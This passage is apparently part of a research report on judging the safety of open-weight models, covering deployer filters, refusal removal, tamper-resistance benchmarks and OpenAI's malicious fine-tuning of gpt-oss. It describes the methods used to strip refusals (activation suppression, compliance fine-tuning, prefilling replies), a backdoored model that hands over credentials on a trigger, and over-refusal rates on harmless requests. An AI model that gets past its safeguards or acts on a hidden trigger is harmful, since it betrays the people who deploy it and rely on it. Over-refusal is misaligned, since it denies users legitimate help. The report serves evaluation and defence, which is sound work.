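| Evasive | 58 | 67 |
| Contradicted the model's belief | 237 | 173 |

Meta attributes the improvement to more structured reasoning, but the new prompt also told the model to always state its true knowledge. That instruction could have produced some or all of the improvement, and Meta doesn't report testing either part alone. It also didn't check whether the new prompt made CWM worse at other tasks, which a company would want to know before adopting it.

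A few lines of text changed CWM's score enough to affect a comparison between models. Judged on final answers alone, CWM was the least honest of the four models under the default settings, behind Qwen3-Coder at 48.4% and Llama 4 Maverick at 49.8%. With the new prompt, it reached about 57% and would have come second. Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick might have improved as well, but Meta tried the prompt only on CWM.

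The weights still matter a great deal. gpt-oss-120b scored 87.3% without any special prompt, far above CWM's best score. But "CWM is 45% honest" is incomplete unless it includes the prompt and whether the grader saw the reasoning. People who use CWM for programming may well run it inside a coding tool with its own system prompt, and Meta's figures don't measure its honesty there.

### What developers ask deployers to add

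A *deployer* is whoever runs a model as part of a product or service. Developers of open-weight models increasingly leave part of the safety work to deployers and tell them so in the *model card*, the document that describes a model and its tests. OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss card that companies "will need to implement extra safeguards" in some contexts to match the protections in its own products. OpenAI chose the name "model card" over its usual "system card" because other organisations would build the systems around these models and make their own decisions about safety.

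Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends specific safeguards for Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. The lab found that it occasionally complies with harmful requests when users disguise them as role-play or ask indirectly, and considers this "best addressed with defense-in-depth rather than relying on the model's refusals alone". The lab encourages deployers to screen both requests and replies, which it considers especially useful for consumer products and busy services, and names Llama Guard as a compatible tool. It also recommends limiting how many requests each user can send, monitoring use and testing the model again for the deployer's own purpose and users. It advises against using Inkling for medical or legal decisions without further training, specialised tests and human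 oversight.

On FORTRESS, where higher scores are better, Inkling scored 78.0% on the dangerous prompts and 95.9% on the harmless ones. The card doesn't give these scores for Inkling with Llama Guard added. A deployer can learn from the card that a filter is advisable, but not how many of the remaining dangerous replies the filter would stop or how many harmless replies it would block.

A filter could also block many legitimate requests. In the same table, the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the dangerous prompts but only 55.1% on the harmless ones, which suggests that nearly half of the legitimate requests were turned away. The table doesn't show whether the model refused them or one of Anthropic's filters blocked them. A deployer choosing a filter needs both scores, with the filter on and with it off.

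### NVIDIA and Microsoft's advice to companies

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published joint guidance for companies that deploy open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the guidance divides the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types.

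Its main claim is that an AI system's risk depends on what the company uses the model for and what safeguards it adds, as well as on how open the model is. A company that runs an open-weight model has to supply the filters and security monitoring that a closed model's provider would often handle. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, similarly lists access controls, monitoring, protection against inappropriate content and compliance with privacy law among the duties that pass to a company running a model itself.

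NVIDIA and Microsoft advise companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. Someone may have altered the files between the developer's release and the company's download. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the file is the one the developer published. If there is no signature, the company should record this as an unresolved risk. Behavioural tests can't replace this check, because they can miss a *backdoor* (harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) if they don't happen to include the trigger. Markovic reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model. When the model encountered the trigger while running through a common coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials.

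The guidance also warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without harming its performance on tasks, so deployers who run a compressed version should repeat the safety tests on it.

NVIDIA followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing the risks found. *助力AI管控* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's report on the December 1 announcement, describes a cycle in which a company tests a model, adds protections aimed at its weaknesses and tests it again. Cisco contributed tools for areas including code security and personal data. Goodfire is developing monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in the model's internal activity.

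Testing before and after adding protections gives a company the comparison that the Inkling card lacks. But if the protections include further training, as in Scale AI's work on Nemotron, the second test is of different weights. Scale's final model resisted more of the dangerous requests, but with reasoning on it also refused 12.5% of harmless ones, up from 8.0%. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Scale have a commercial interest in this approach because they sell products or services to companies deploying AI, though the advice to test the actual product is still sound.

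### The argument from intended use

Some people would say that evaluators should test a model the way its developer recommends using it. A chat model without its proper template may produce garbled answers, which are not a fair test of its ability. By the same reasoning, if a developer clearly says that its model needs a filter in a consumer product, testing it without one measures a use that the developer advised against.

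Testing models with their recommended protections could also encourage developers to give deployers better ones. Writing, testing and maintaining a filter costs money. If evaluators ignore every protection outside the weights, a developer that provides a good filter gets no more credit than one that provides nothing.

An obvious objection to testing this way is that anyone who downloads the model can delete the prompt and leave out the filter. An attacker needs almost no skill to do this. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to concentrate on measures that take effect before release or keep working inside the weights afterwards. In their framework, a developer should publish the weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is acceptable both for the original model and for versions others may make from it, including "uncensored" ones. A recommended filter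 does not help the developer meet the second condition.

If the recommended setup determines the safety score, a developer has an incentive to recommend a very restrictive prompt that makes its model look safe but that few users will keep. Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests that a cautious prompt can be annoying enough to drop. An evaluator could guard against this by scoring helpfulness under the same prompt, so that a developer couldn't use one setup for its safety results and another for its capability results.

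Much safety advice is also too vague to test. "Use content filtering and monitoring" doesn't specify which filter to use, how strict to make it or what to do when it flags something. Two evaluators could follow that advice and build systems with very different results. A recommendation defines a configuration only if the developer provides the exact prompt, the filter version and the filter settings.

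Where the developer puts its advice probably matters as well. People who run the standard code get a safety prompt automatically if it is part of the chat template, but have to find and copy it if it appears only in a document. So an evaluator interested in ordinary use has good reason to include a prompt that the template inserts, but should have some evidence that people follow written advice before assuming they do.

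The argument from intended use is therefore weak when people who control the model deliberately misuse it. It is much stronger when the person running the model wants the safeguards to work and the person who might cause harm cannot remove them.

### A company chatbot

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers to answer customers' questions. It adds a system prompt that limits the model to banking, and a filter that checks each request and reply. Customers can only type into a text box, so they can't change the weights, delete the prompt or switch off the filter, and the bank has good reason to keep these in place. Anyone can remove the safeguards from their own copy of the model, but this doesn't change the bank's copy.

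To judge this chatbot, an evaluator should test the configuration the bank runs, including its prompt, filter, reasoning setting and access to documents or accounts. If the bank has compressed or retrained the model, the evaluator should test that version. The developer's recommended setup is a reasonable place to start, but the developer couldn't have anticipated the bank's instructions or the information its chatbot can reach.

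A customer can still try to get the model to ignore its prompt. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow system instructions over a user's when they conflict, but a clever message may overcome this training. A separate filter doesn't depend on the chat model following its prompt. Testers should therefore attack the whole chatbot as a determined customer would, with disguised requests and long conversations. They should also consider that the bank can read its logs and close accounts.

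The bank has to test the model and filter together because the same disguised requests may get past both. In an invented example, the model receives ten harmful requests a day and answers 20% of them, giving two harmful replies a day. A filter that catches 90% of such replies would reduce this to one every five days. But the requests that get past the model may be the best disguised, and the same disguise may fool the filter. If the filter catches only half of those replies, one harmful reply a day remains, five times as many as the bank would expect from testing the model and filter separately and multiplying the results.

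The filter can also block legitimate conversations. If it blocks 2% of them, about 200 customers a day won't get help. A bank might accept that if the harmful replies the filter prevents could expose customers' accounts, but not if they were merely rude. The developer can't make this decision for every deployer, which is one reason to report the number of harmless requests blocked alongside the number of harmful ones answered.

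The bank would still benefit from testing the model without its filter. Filters can fail or go offline, and an engineer might disable one by mistake during an update. A short failure may do little damage if the model alone answers 2% of harmful requests, but if it answers 80%, the bank may want the chatbot to shut down automatically whenever the filter stops working.

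## Testing with the refusals removed

Someone who downloads the model can change it, unlike the bank's customers, who can only type into a text box. One of the easiest changes is to stop it refusing. As CAISI noted, tests of the published weights give only a lower bound on misuse. Testing a copy with the refusals removed is a way to find out how far the real figure is above that bound.

### Why the knowledge survives

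Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and in many chat models a single direction in these activations seems to largely control whether the model refuses. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported this in 2024, and Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) build on it in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Suppressing that direction stops most refusals and leaves much of the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

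How much removing refusals affects a model's other abilities depends on the model and the task. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), suppressing the refusal direction in six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, changed their scores on a broad exam of academic subjects by at most 2.1 percentage points. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the same kind of intervention typically cut reasoning models' scores on difficult maths, science and logic tests by 5–30% in relative terms. In those models, refusal may not be fully separable from the ability to reason.

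People get around refusals in three main ways:

- **Further training.** They train the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.
- **Changes to activations.** They suppress the refusal direction while the model runs, or edit the weights so that the change is permanent. This takes no training.
- **Control of the prompt and the start of the reply.** Someone running a model privately can write the system prompt and also the opening words of the model's answer. A model whose answer already begins with agreement is more likely to continue than to refuse.

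Controlling the start of the reply doesn't change the published weights, so it is an aggressive form of prompting. It still belongs in this kind of test because the developer of a downloaded model can't prevent it the way a hosted service can.

### The safety gap

The *safety gap* is the difference between a model's usable dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) presents software for estimating it.

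Ideally, an evaluator would ask a model realistic questions about weapons and compare its replies with experts' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They instead combine two simpler measurements:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate*

*safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before*

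The accuracy comes from a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The software also checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model was about to refuse. The compliance rate comes from 1,111 openly dangerous requests, and an AI grader judges whether the model complied.

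Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals in two ways, by training the models further on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers and by the activation method.

In biology, the largest Llama model as released answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but complied with only 3% of the dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. The further training left its accuracy at 85% but raised its compliance to 80%, so its score rose to 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, about 0.65.

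The table applies the same calculation to five Llama models, using further training to remove the refusals.

| Parameters | Accuracy before / after | Compliance before / after | Effective dangerous capability before / after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
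| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

The paper's main finding is that the gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest. An evaluator who tested only the released models would have seen almost no difference in danger between the 1-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions.

The increase isn't steady, though. The 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because it already complied with 18% of the dangerous requests as released. A small gap can therefore mean either that the safeguards are hard to remove or that the released model had few to remove.

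The smallest Qwen model, an extreme case, complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests as released. The further training lowered its accuracy from 0.51 to 0.45 and its compliance to 51%, so its score fell from 0.38 to 0.23 and its safety gap was negative. The training probably damaged this very small model, and certainly didn't strengthen its safeguards. Publishing both scores, not just the difference, would avoid this confusion.

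The method of removal also affects the score. The activation method raised the 8-billion Llama model's compliance to 98%, giving it a score of 0.73. That is higher than the 405-billion model's 0.68, but only because the researchers couldn't make a good copy of the larger model with the activation method. If such a copy had also complied with 98% of requests, it would have scored 0.83.

When compliance gets this close to 100%, effective dangerous capability is almost the same as accuracy. Comparing refusal-removed models then mostly measures differences in their knowledge. That is useful for estimating what an attacker could get, but almost useless for judging how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

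The formula is rough. A model that complied with every request but knew nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing among four options. Recognising a correct option is also easier than writing instructions that work. The multiplication assumes that a model is as competent on dangerous requests as on the harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may overstate the danger if this is wrong. A score of 0.68 is best used to compare configurations of similar models, not as a 68% chance of getting useful help with a weapon.

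Their results cover two old model families with fairly ordinary refusal training. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), their shorter account, adds that their small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do.

### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Developers could narrow the gap by making refusals harder to remove. Several research groups have proposed ways to do this, but each tended to test its own defence against its own attacks, so it was hard to tell which defences worked.

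Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH* to run the same tests on different models and defences. The University of Waterloo's report on this research said that all 21 models tested had lost their safeguards. The 21 were mostly Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters, and five had extra defences against tampering.

An attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings. A real attacker would try others, so Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, adjusting the settings as they went. They then chose the trial with the most harmful replies among those in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. An AI grader scored the replies from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

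Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no extra defence scored 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller experiment on larger models, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 0.93, so greater size didn't seem to protect a model.

The extra defences achieved little. One called TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general knowledge test from 45% to about 18%. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much ability. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack, and one cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a half-hearted attacker, or reduce the damage when someone weakens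 a model by accident.

Eight of the nine attacks in *TAMPERBENCH* involve further training, and much research on defences focuses on such attacks, but an attacker may not need to train anything. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests three small models against attacks that require no training. One model had learned safe behaviour during pretraining, and another had a safeguard meant to ruin the model if anyone trained it for harm. The attacks either combined a malicious system prompt with control of the start of the reply, or suppressed refusals in the model's activations. Harmful replies increased substantially despite these safeguards.

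Kuo and colleagues measured the same problem. They protected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with either TAR or SEAM, a self-destructive safeguard, and then removed refusals with the activation method. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each protected model answered on three standard sets.

| Set of requests | SEAM before / after | TAR before / after |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% / 73% | 5% / 26% |
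| AdvBench | 0% / 96% | 4% / 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% / 93% | 29% / 33% |

TAR was more robust than SEAM, but neither was reliable. Both were designed to resist training but left the harmful knowledge in the model, so a different kind of attack could still access it.

For their highest figures, Kuo and colleagues made 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. A single version of the SEAM model, chosen in advance on separate requests, answered 84% of AdvBench, 58% of BeaverTails and 8% of HarmBench. With five versions, the HarmBench figure rose to 90%. The highest figures therefore apply to an attacker who tries many versions, and someone who downloads a single altered copy might get far fewer requests answered.

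The activation method is popularly called abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that newer models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors in some families but not in others.

### How a small change can reverse the verdict

Two evaluators can test the same defence against the same attack and reach opposite conclusions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by repeating the published tests of the defences TAR and RepNoise.

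Qi and colleagues examined a version of TAR that was meant to remove a Llama model's knowledge of biological weapons. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to only about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times with the developers' code, changing only the random seed, which controls chance variations in training. In its most successful run, each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

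The original results were within the wide range that Qi and colleagues observed, so TAR's developers had not reported anything false. But their results were only one sample from that range, and an attacker can rerun the attack to get others.

The same attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program instead of the developers' own. Slight adjustments to the training settings had a similar effect.

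Qi and colleagues didn't need to attack an earlier version of the TAR model to show that it had kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. The standard test had missed this knowledge because it left out Llama's usual chat template and scored only the answer letter the model ranked highest. When they added the template and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%.

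RepNoise was meant to remove harmful information from a model, but training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Those examples didn't contain the hazardous information, so it must still have been in the model.

Averaging results across attacks can hide such failures. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported the average, but 20 of the 28 were variations on training with the same data. A defence that stops 27 of 28 attacks has an excellent average, yet anyone who knows about the remaining attack can still get past the defence.

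Qi and colleagues compare this with the certification of safes. A rating of TL-15 means that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A claim about a model's safeguards could likewise state which alterations the evaluator tried, how many times and with how much computing power. A failed attack shows only that this attempt didn't work, while one success proves that someone can remove the safeguard.

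### Damaged models and useless answers

Removing refusals can also make a model worse at other tasks, which can lead an evaluator to underestimate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues checked for this with harmless trivia questions. Further training lowered the rated quality of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers from 0.93 to 0.70, while the activation method left it at 0.92. The multiple-choice biology score barely changed with either method, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

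*TAMPERBENCH* limits capability loss for the same reason. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the replies that seemed most harmful, one tampering method reduced Qwen3-8B's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may agree to any request but be of little use to someone planning an attack.

An evaluator can catch this problem by giving the original and altered models the same harmless tasks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes this check on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The original scored 0.87 and the refusal-removed copy scored slightly less, 0.81. A copy with further training in chemistry scored 1.41, so the refusal-removed copy fell far short of what someone could get out of those weights.

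A copy with the refusals removed may add little on multiple-choice questions that the published model already answers without refusing, as with Meta's Code World Model. It is more useful for long practical tasks.

The opposite mistake is to treat every answer as useful. An evaluator may not be able to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, and then using eight known techniques to get past the refusals. Mathematics problems have known answers, so the team could check whether the replies were correct. They also disguised ordinary sums as dangerous requests, for instance by asking about adding bombs instead of numbers.

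They define the *jailbreak tax* as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when someone gets past its refusals:

*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after bypass) ÷ original accuracy*

If a model originally solved 90% of the problems and solved 45% of those it answered after the bypass, the tax would be 50%. In the experiments, techniques that heavily reworded the request reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Others got past the refusals just as well with almost no loss of accuracy.

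A high compliance rate can therefore overstate the danger if most of the answers are wrong. But if the evaluator used a technique that greatly reduces accuracy, the wrong answers can also understate what the model could do for someone with a better technique. Some techniques reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the refusal training in these experiments hid the ability without destroying much of it. However, the experiments used mathematics as a stand-in, and a technique may not reduce accuracy by the same amount in chemistry or hacking.

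The choice of grader can also change the compliance rate. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, compared five AI graders with a person's judgements of 300 replies to unsafe requests. On whether the model had complied, GPT-5 agreed with the person 99.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B agreed 68.3% of the time. Two evaluators using these graders on identical replies could report very different compliance rates.

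### One altered copy can serve everyone

Most people who want a model without refusals won't have to remove the refusals themselves. If an expert spends a 40-hour week altering a model and publishes the copy for free, a thousand people can download it without doing any of that work. Their own skill then matters little, beyond what they need to find and run the file.

Experts have been able to remove refusals fairly quickly for some time. Sokhansanj recounts early studies on Llama models, including one in which researchers removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. People have since automated much of the work, so these studies are now mainly of historical interest. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates that people published about 89 new altered models a month on Hugging Face before an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and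 about 338 a month afterwards.

Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 per model. These versions can remain available if the original is removed. Hugging Face no longer lists one account that had posted 936 of them, but 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate.

Download counts are harder to interpret, because one person may download a file many times and many people may use a single downloaded copy. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unmodified Qwen model. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some repositories may hold models that nobody altered specifically to remove refusals.

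Sokhansanj checked whether a sample of the models worked as advertised. Given 50 unsafe requests, 20 altered models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones. An altered copy is therefore much more likely to comply with unsafe requests, but may still refuse some.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, give a larger count of 11,598 "uncensored" models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. But their count includes models that never had refusals, such as the most downloaded, a base model with more than 19 million downloads. The count therefore indicates how widely models without safeguards circulate, but not how many people downloaded one that somebody had altered. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the models had spread to at least one of five other hosting sites, which makes them harder to withdraw.

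Developers are building products on the altered copies too. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend them, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. That proportion is uncertain because an AI model did the classifying and nobody measured its error rate. New applications became much more common from mid-2025, as altered models became easier to install. This was months before the automated tool appeared, so easy access seems to have mattered more than the number of altered models.

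These counts support the argument from sharing, but they don't measure how much harm results. People also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks as examples.

Sharing altered copies also works less well for the largest models. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Most amateurs would need a company to host an altered copy of a much larger model, and Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a major hosting marketplace in October 2025. That barrier may not last, since 10a Labs describes a commercial service that already sells access to altered models.

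Hosting sites could also make copies harder to find. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions in 10a Labs' data, so removing a few accounts could affect much of the supply. Removing them wouldn't delete the files people already have, and other people could start making compressed versions.

An evaluator deciding whether a developer should publish a model has to make a refusal-removed copy themselves, because other people can't make one until the model is public. They should try more than one method and check that the copy still works well. After release, they can also test the altered copies that people download. Some will be damaged or will still refuse, but others may work better than the evaluator's own.

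## Testing after training the model to be dangerous

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only the skills the model already has. An attacker with more time and money can also train the model to do the harmful task better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists undoing a model's safety training and optimising its performance for harmful applications as separate ways to misuse open weights.

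### Removing refusals and adding skill

Removing refusals makes a model willing to answer, but further training can also make its answers much better. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, a Llama model given further training in chemistry scored far higher than the copy with its refusals removed.

Testing the published weights gives only a lower bound on the model's potential for misuse. In malicious fine-tuning, an evaluator tries to do everything a real attacker could do and more. If the evaluator succeeds, the altered model should be at least as capable as any an attacker could make, so its score is an upper estimate of the capability an attacker could get.

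This test works only if the evaluator is better at tampering with the model than the attacker is. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as a way to get a tighter upper bound on what people could extract from the weights, but a better attacker can exceed the result of a weak simulation. Anyone using the result needs to know which attacker the evaluator was simulating and how hard the evaluator tried.

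### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work and note that developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which doesn't account for changes an attacker might make to the weights.

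The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. This attacker could do a lot of extra training, but lacked the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's internal training methods, which were probably better than those most outsiders had.

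The researchers first trained a nearly finished version of the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost 0%, and it kept its general ability on tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. They then made a biology version, with specialist training and training in web search, and a cybersecurity version, trained on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They didn't release any of these versions.

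OpenAI's safety policy sets a "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold in biology and cybersecurity. So if gpt-oss scored below o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI had some reason to think gpt-oss was below the threshold too. This reasoning depends on the tests ranking models in roughly the same order as their real danger.

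### The biology results

On one biology test, refusals hid gpt-oss's ability. The test asks for long answers about the stages of creating and releasing a biological weapon, and experts score about 20%. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

The table gives the results for all four of the main biology tests, using expert scores from the paper and from OpenAI's model card.

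| Test | What it measures | Experts' score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of how to carry out a biological attack | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
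| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |

ProtocolQA mattered most to the verdict. The researchers had added training material specifically to help the model find mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it still did worse than the experts. The model beat o3 by one point on the tacit knowledge test and scored lower than o3 on the other three.

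SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 in this wider evaluation, and its answers were less thorough.

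Most of the model's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. An attacker with much less money might therefore get much of the benefit by downloading a copy with the refusals already removed and connecting it to a search tool, so the million-dollar budget may have added less danger than it seems to.

### Why the hacking scores barely moved

The cybersecurity version scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the study can't show whether the training helped. In the OpenAI model card's version of this test, the trained model came within three percentage points of o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, which required stringing together the steps of an attack. No model completed any of them without help.

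Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't raise its score. Web browsing also helped little, because the trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and what it found online helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

Most of the model's failures also had little to do with hacking knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out long tasks, so more hacking practice did little to fix these problems.

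The researchers also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can simply try again, so they also estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They used this formula, written here with the result as a fraction:

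*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α (alpha) adjusts for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, every attempt is independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones, because the square root of 100 is ten. With *p* at 20%, the 100 attempts have about an 89% chance of producing at least one success.

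For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts. Someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computer could make that many, but that many attempts on another organisation's live system would probably attract attention.

### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might get more capability out of the model. Their training dataset was fairly small and, for instance, contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

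Their error margins also leave out how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training, because they calculated the margins only by resampling the models' answers. Qi and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs could reverse the conclusion about whether a safeguard works, so a single disappointing run is weak evidence that an attack can't work.

The researchers maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from those models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, so this error didn't favour its preference. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that releasing gpt-oss would add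 only limited new harm.

The comparison with o3 is more reassuring, because the same imbalance makes it a stricter test of gpt-oss. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals but gave it no extra training to make it dangerous. On most tests, gpt-oss still scored lower, even with that training.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published an account of its review in October 2025. The reviewers at METR had seen an early draft, details of the training data and results from maliciously fine-tuning another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

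METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI's model card counts nine of the 17 as adopted, but its own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Protective measures | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

In the model card, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. The card has no separate count for METR, which may have taken its figure of nine from there.

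The review improved the study. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added the training material on faulty laboratory procedures after METR asked for data closer to that test. METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 already beat the experts on the other three biology tests METR considered, so a model's ProtocolQA score could determine whether it counted as High.

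METR's main complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for the High threshold, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how and why it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the altered gpt-oss fell far short of the threshold or only just missed it. The closest public reference points are o3, which OpenAI placed below the threshold in biology, and the later ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having reached the threshold.

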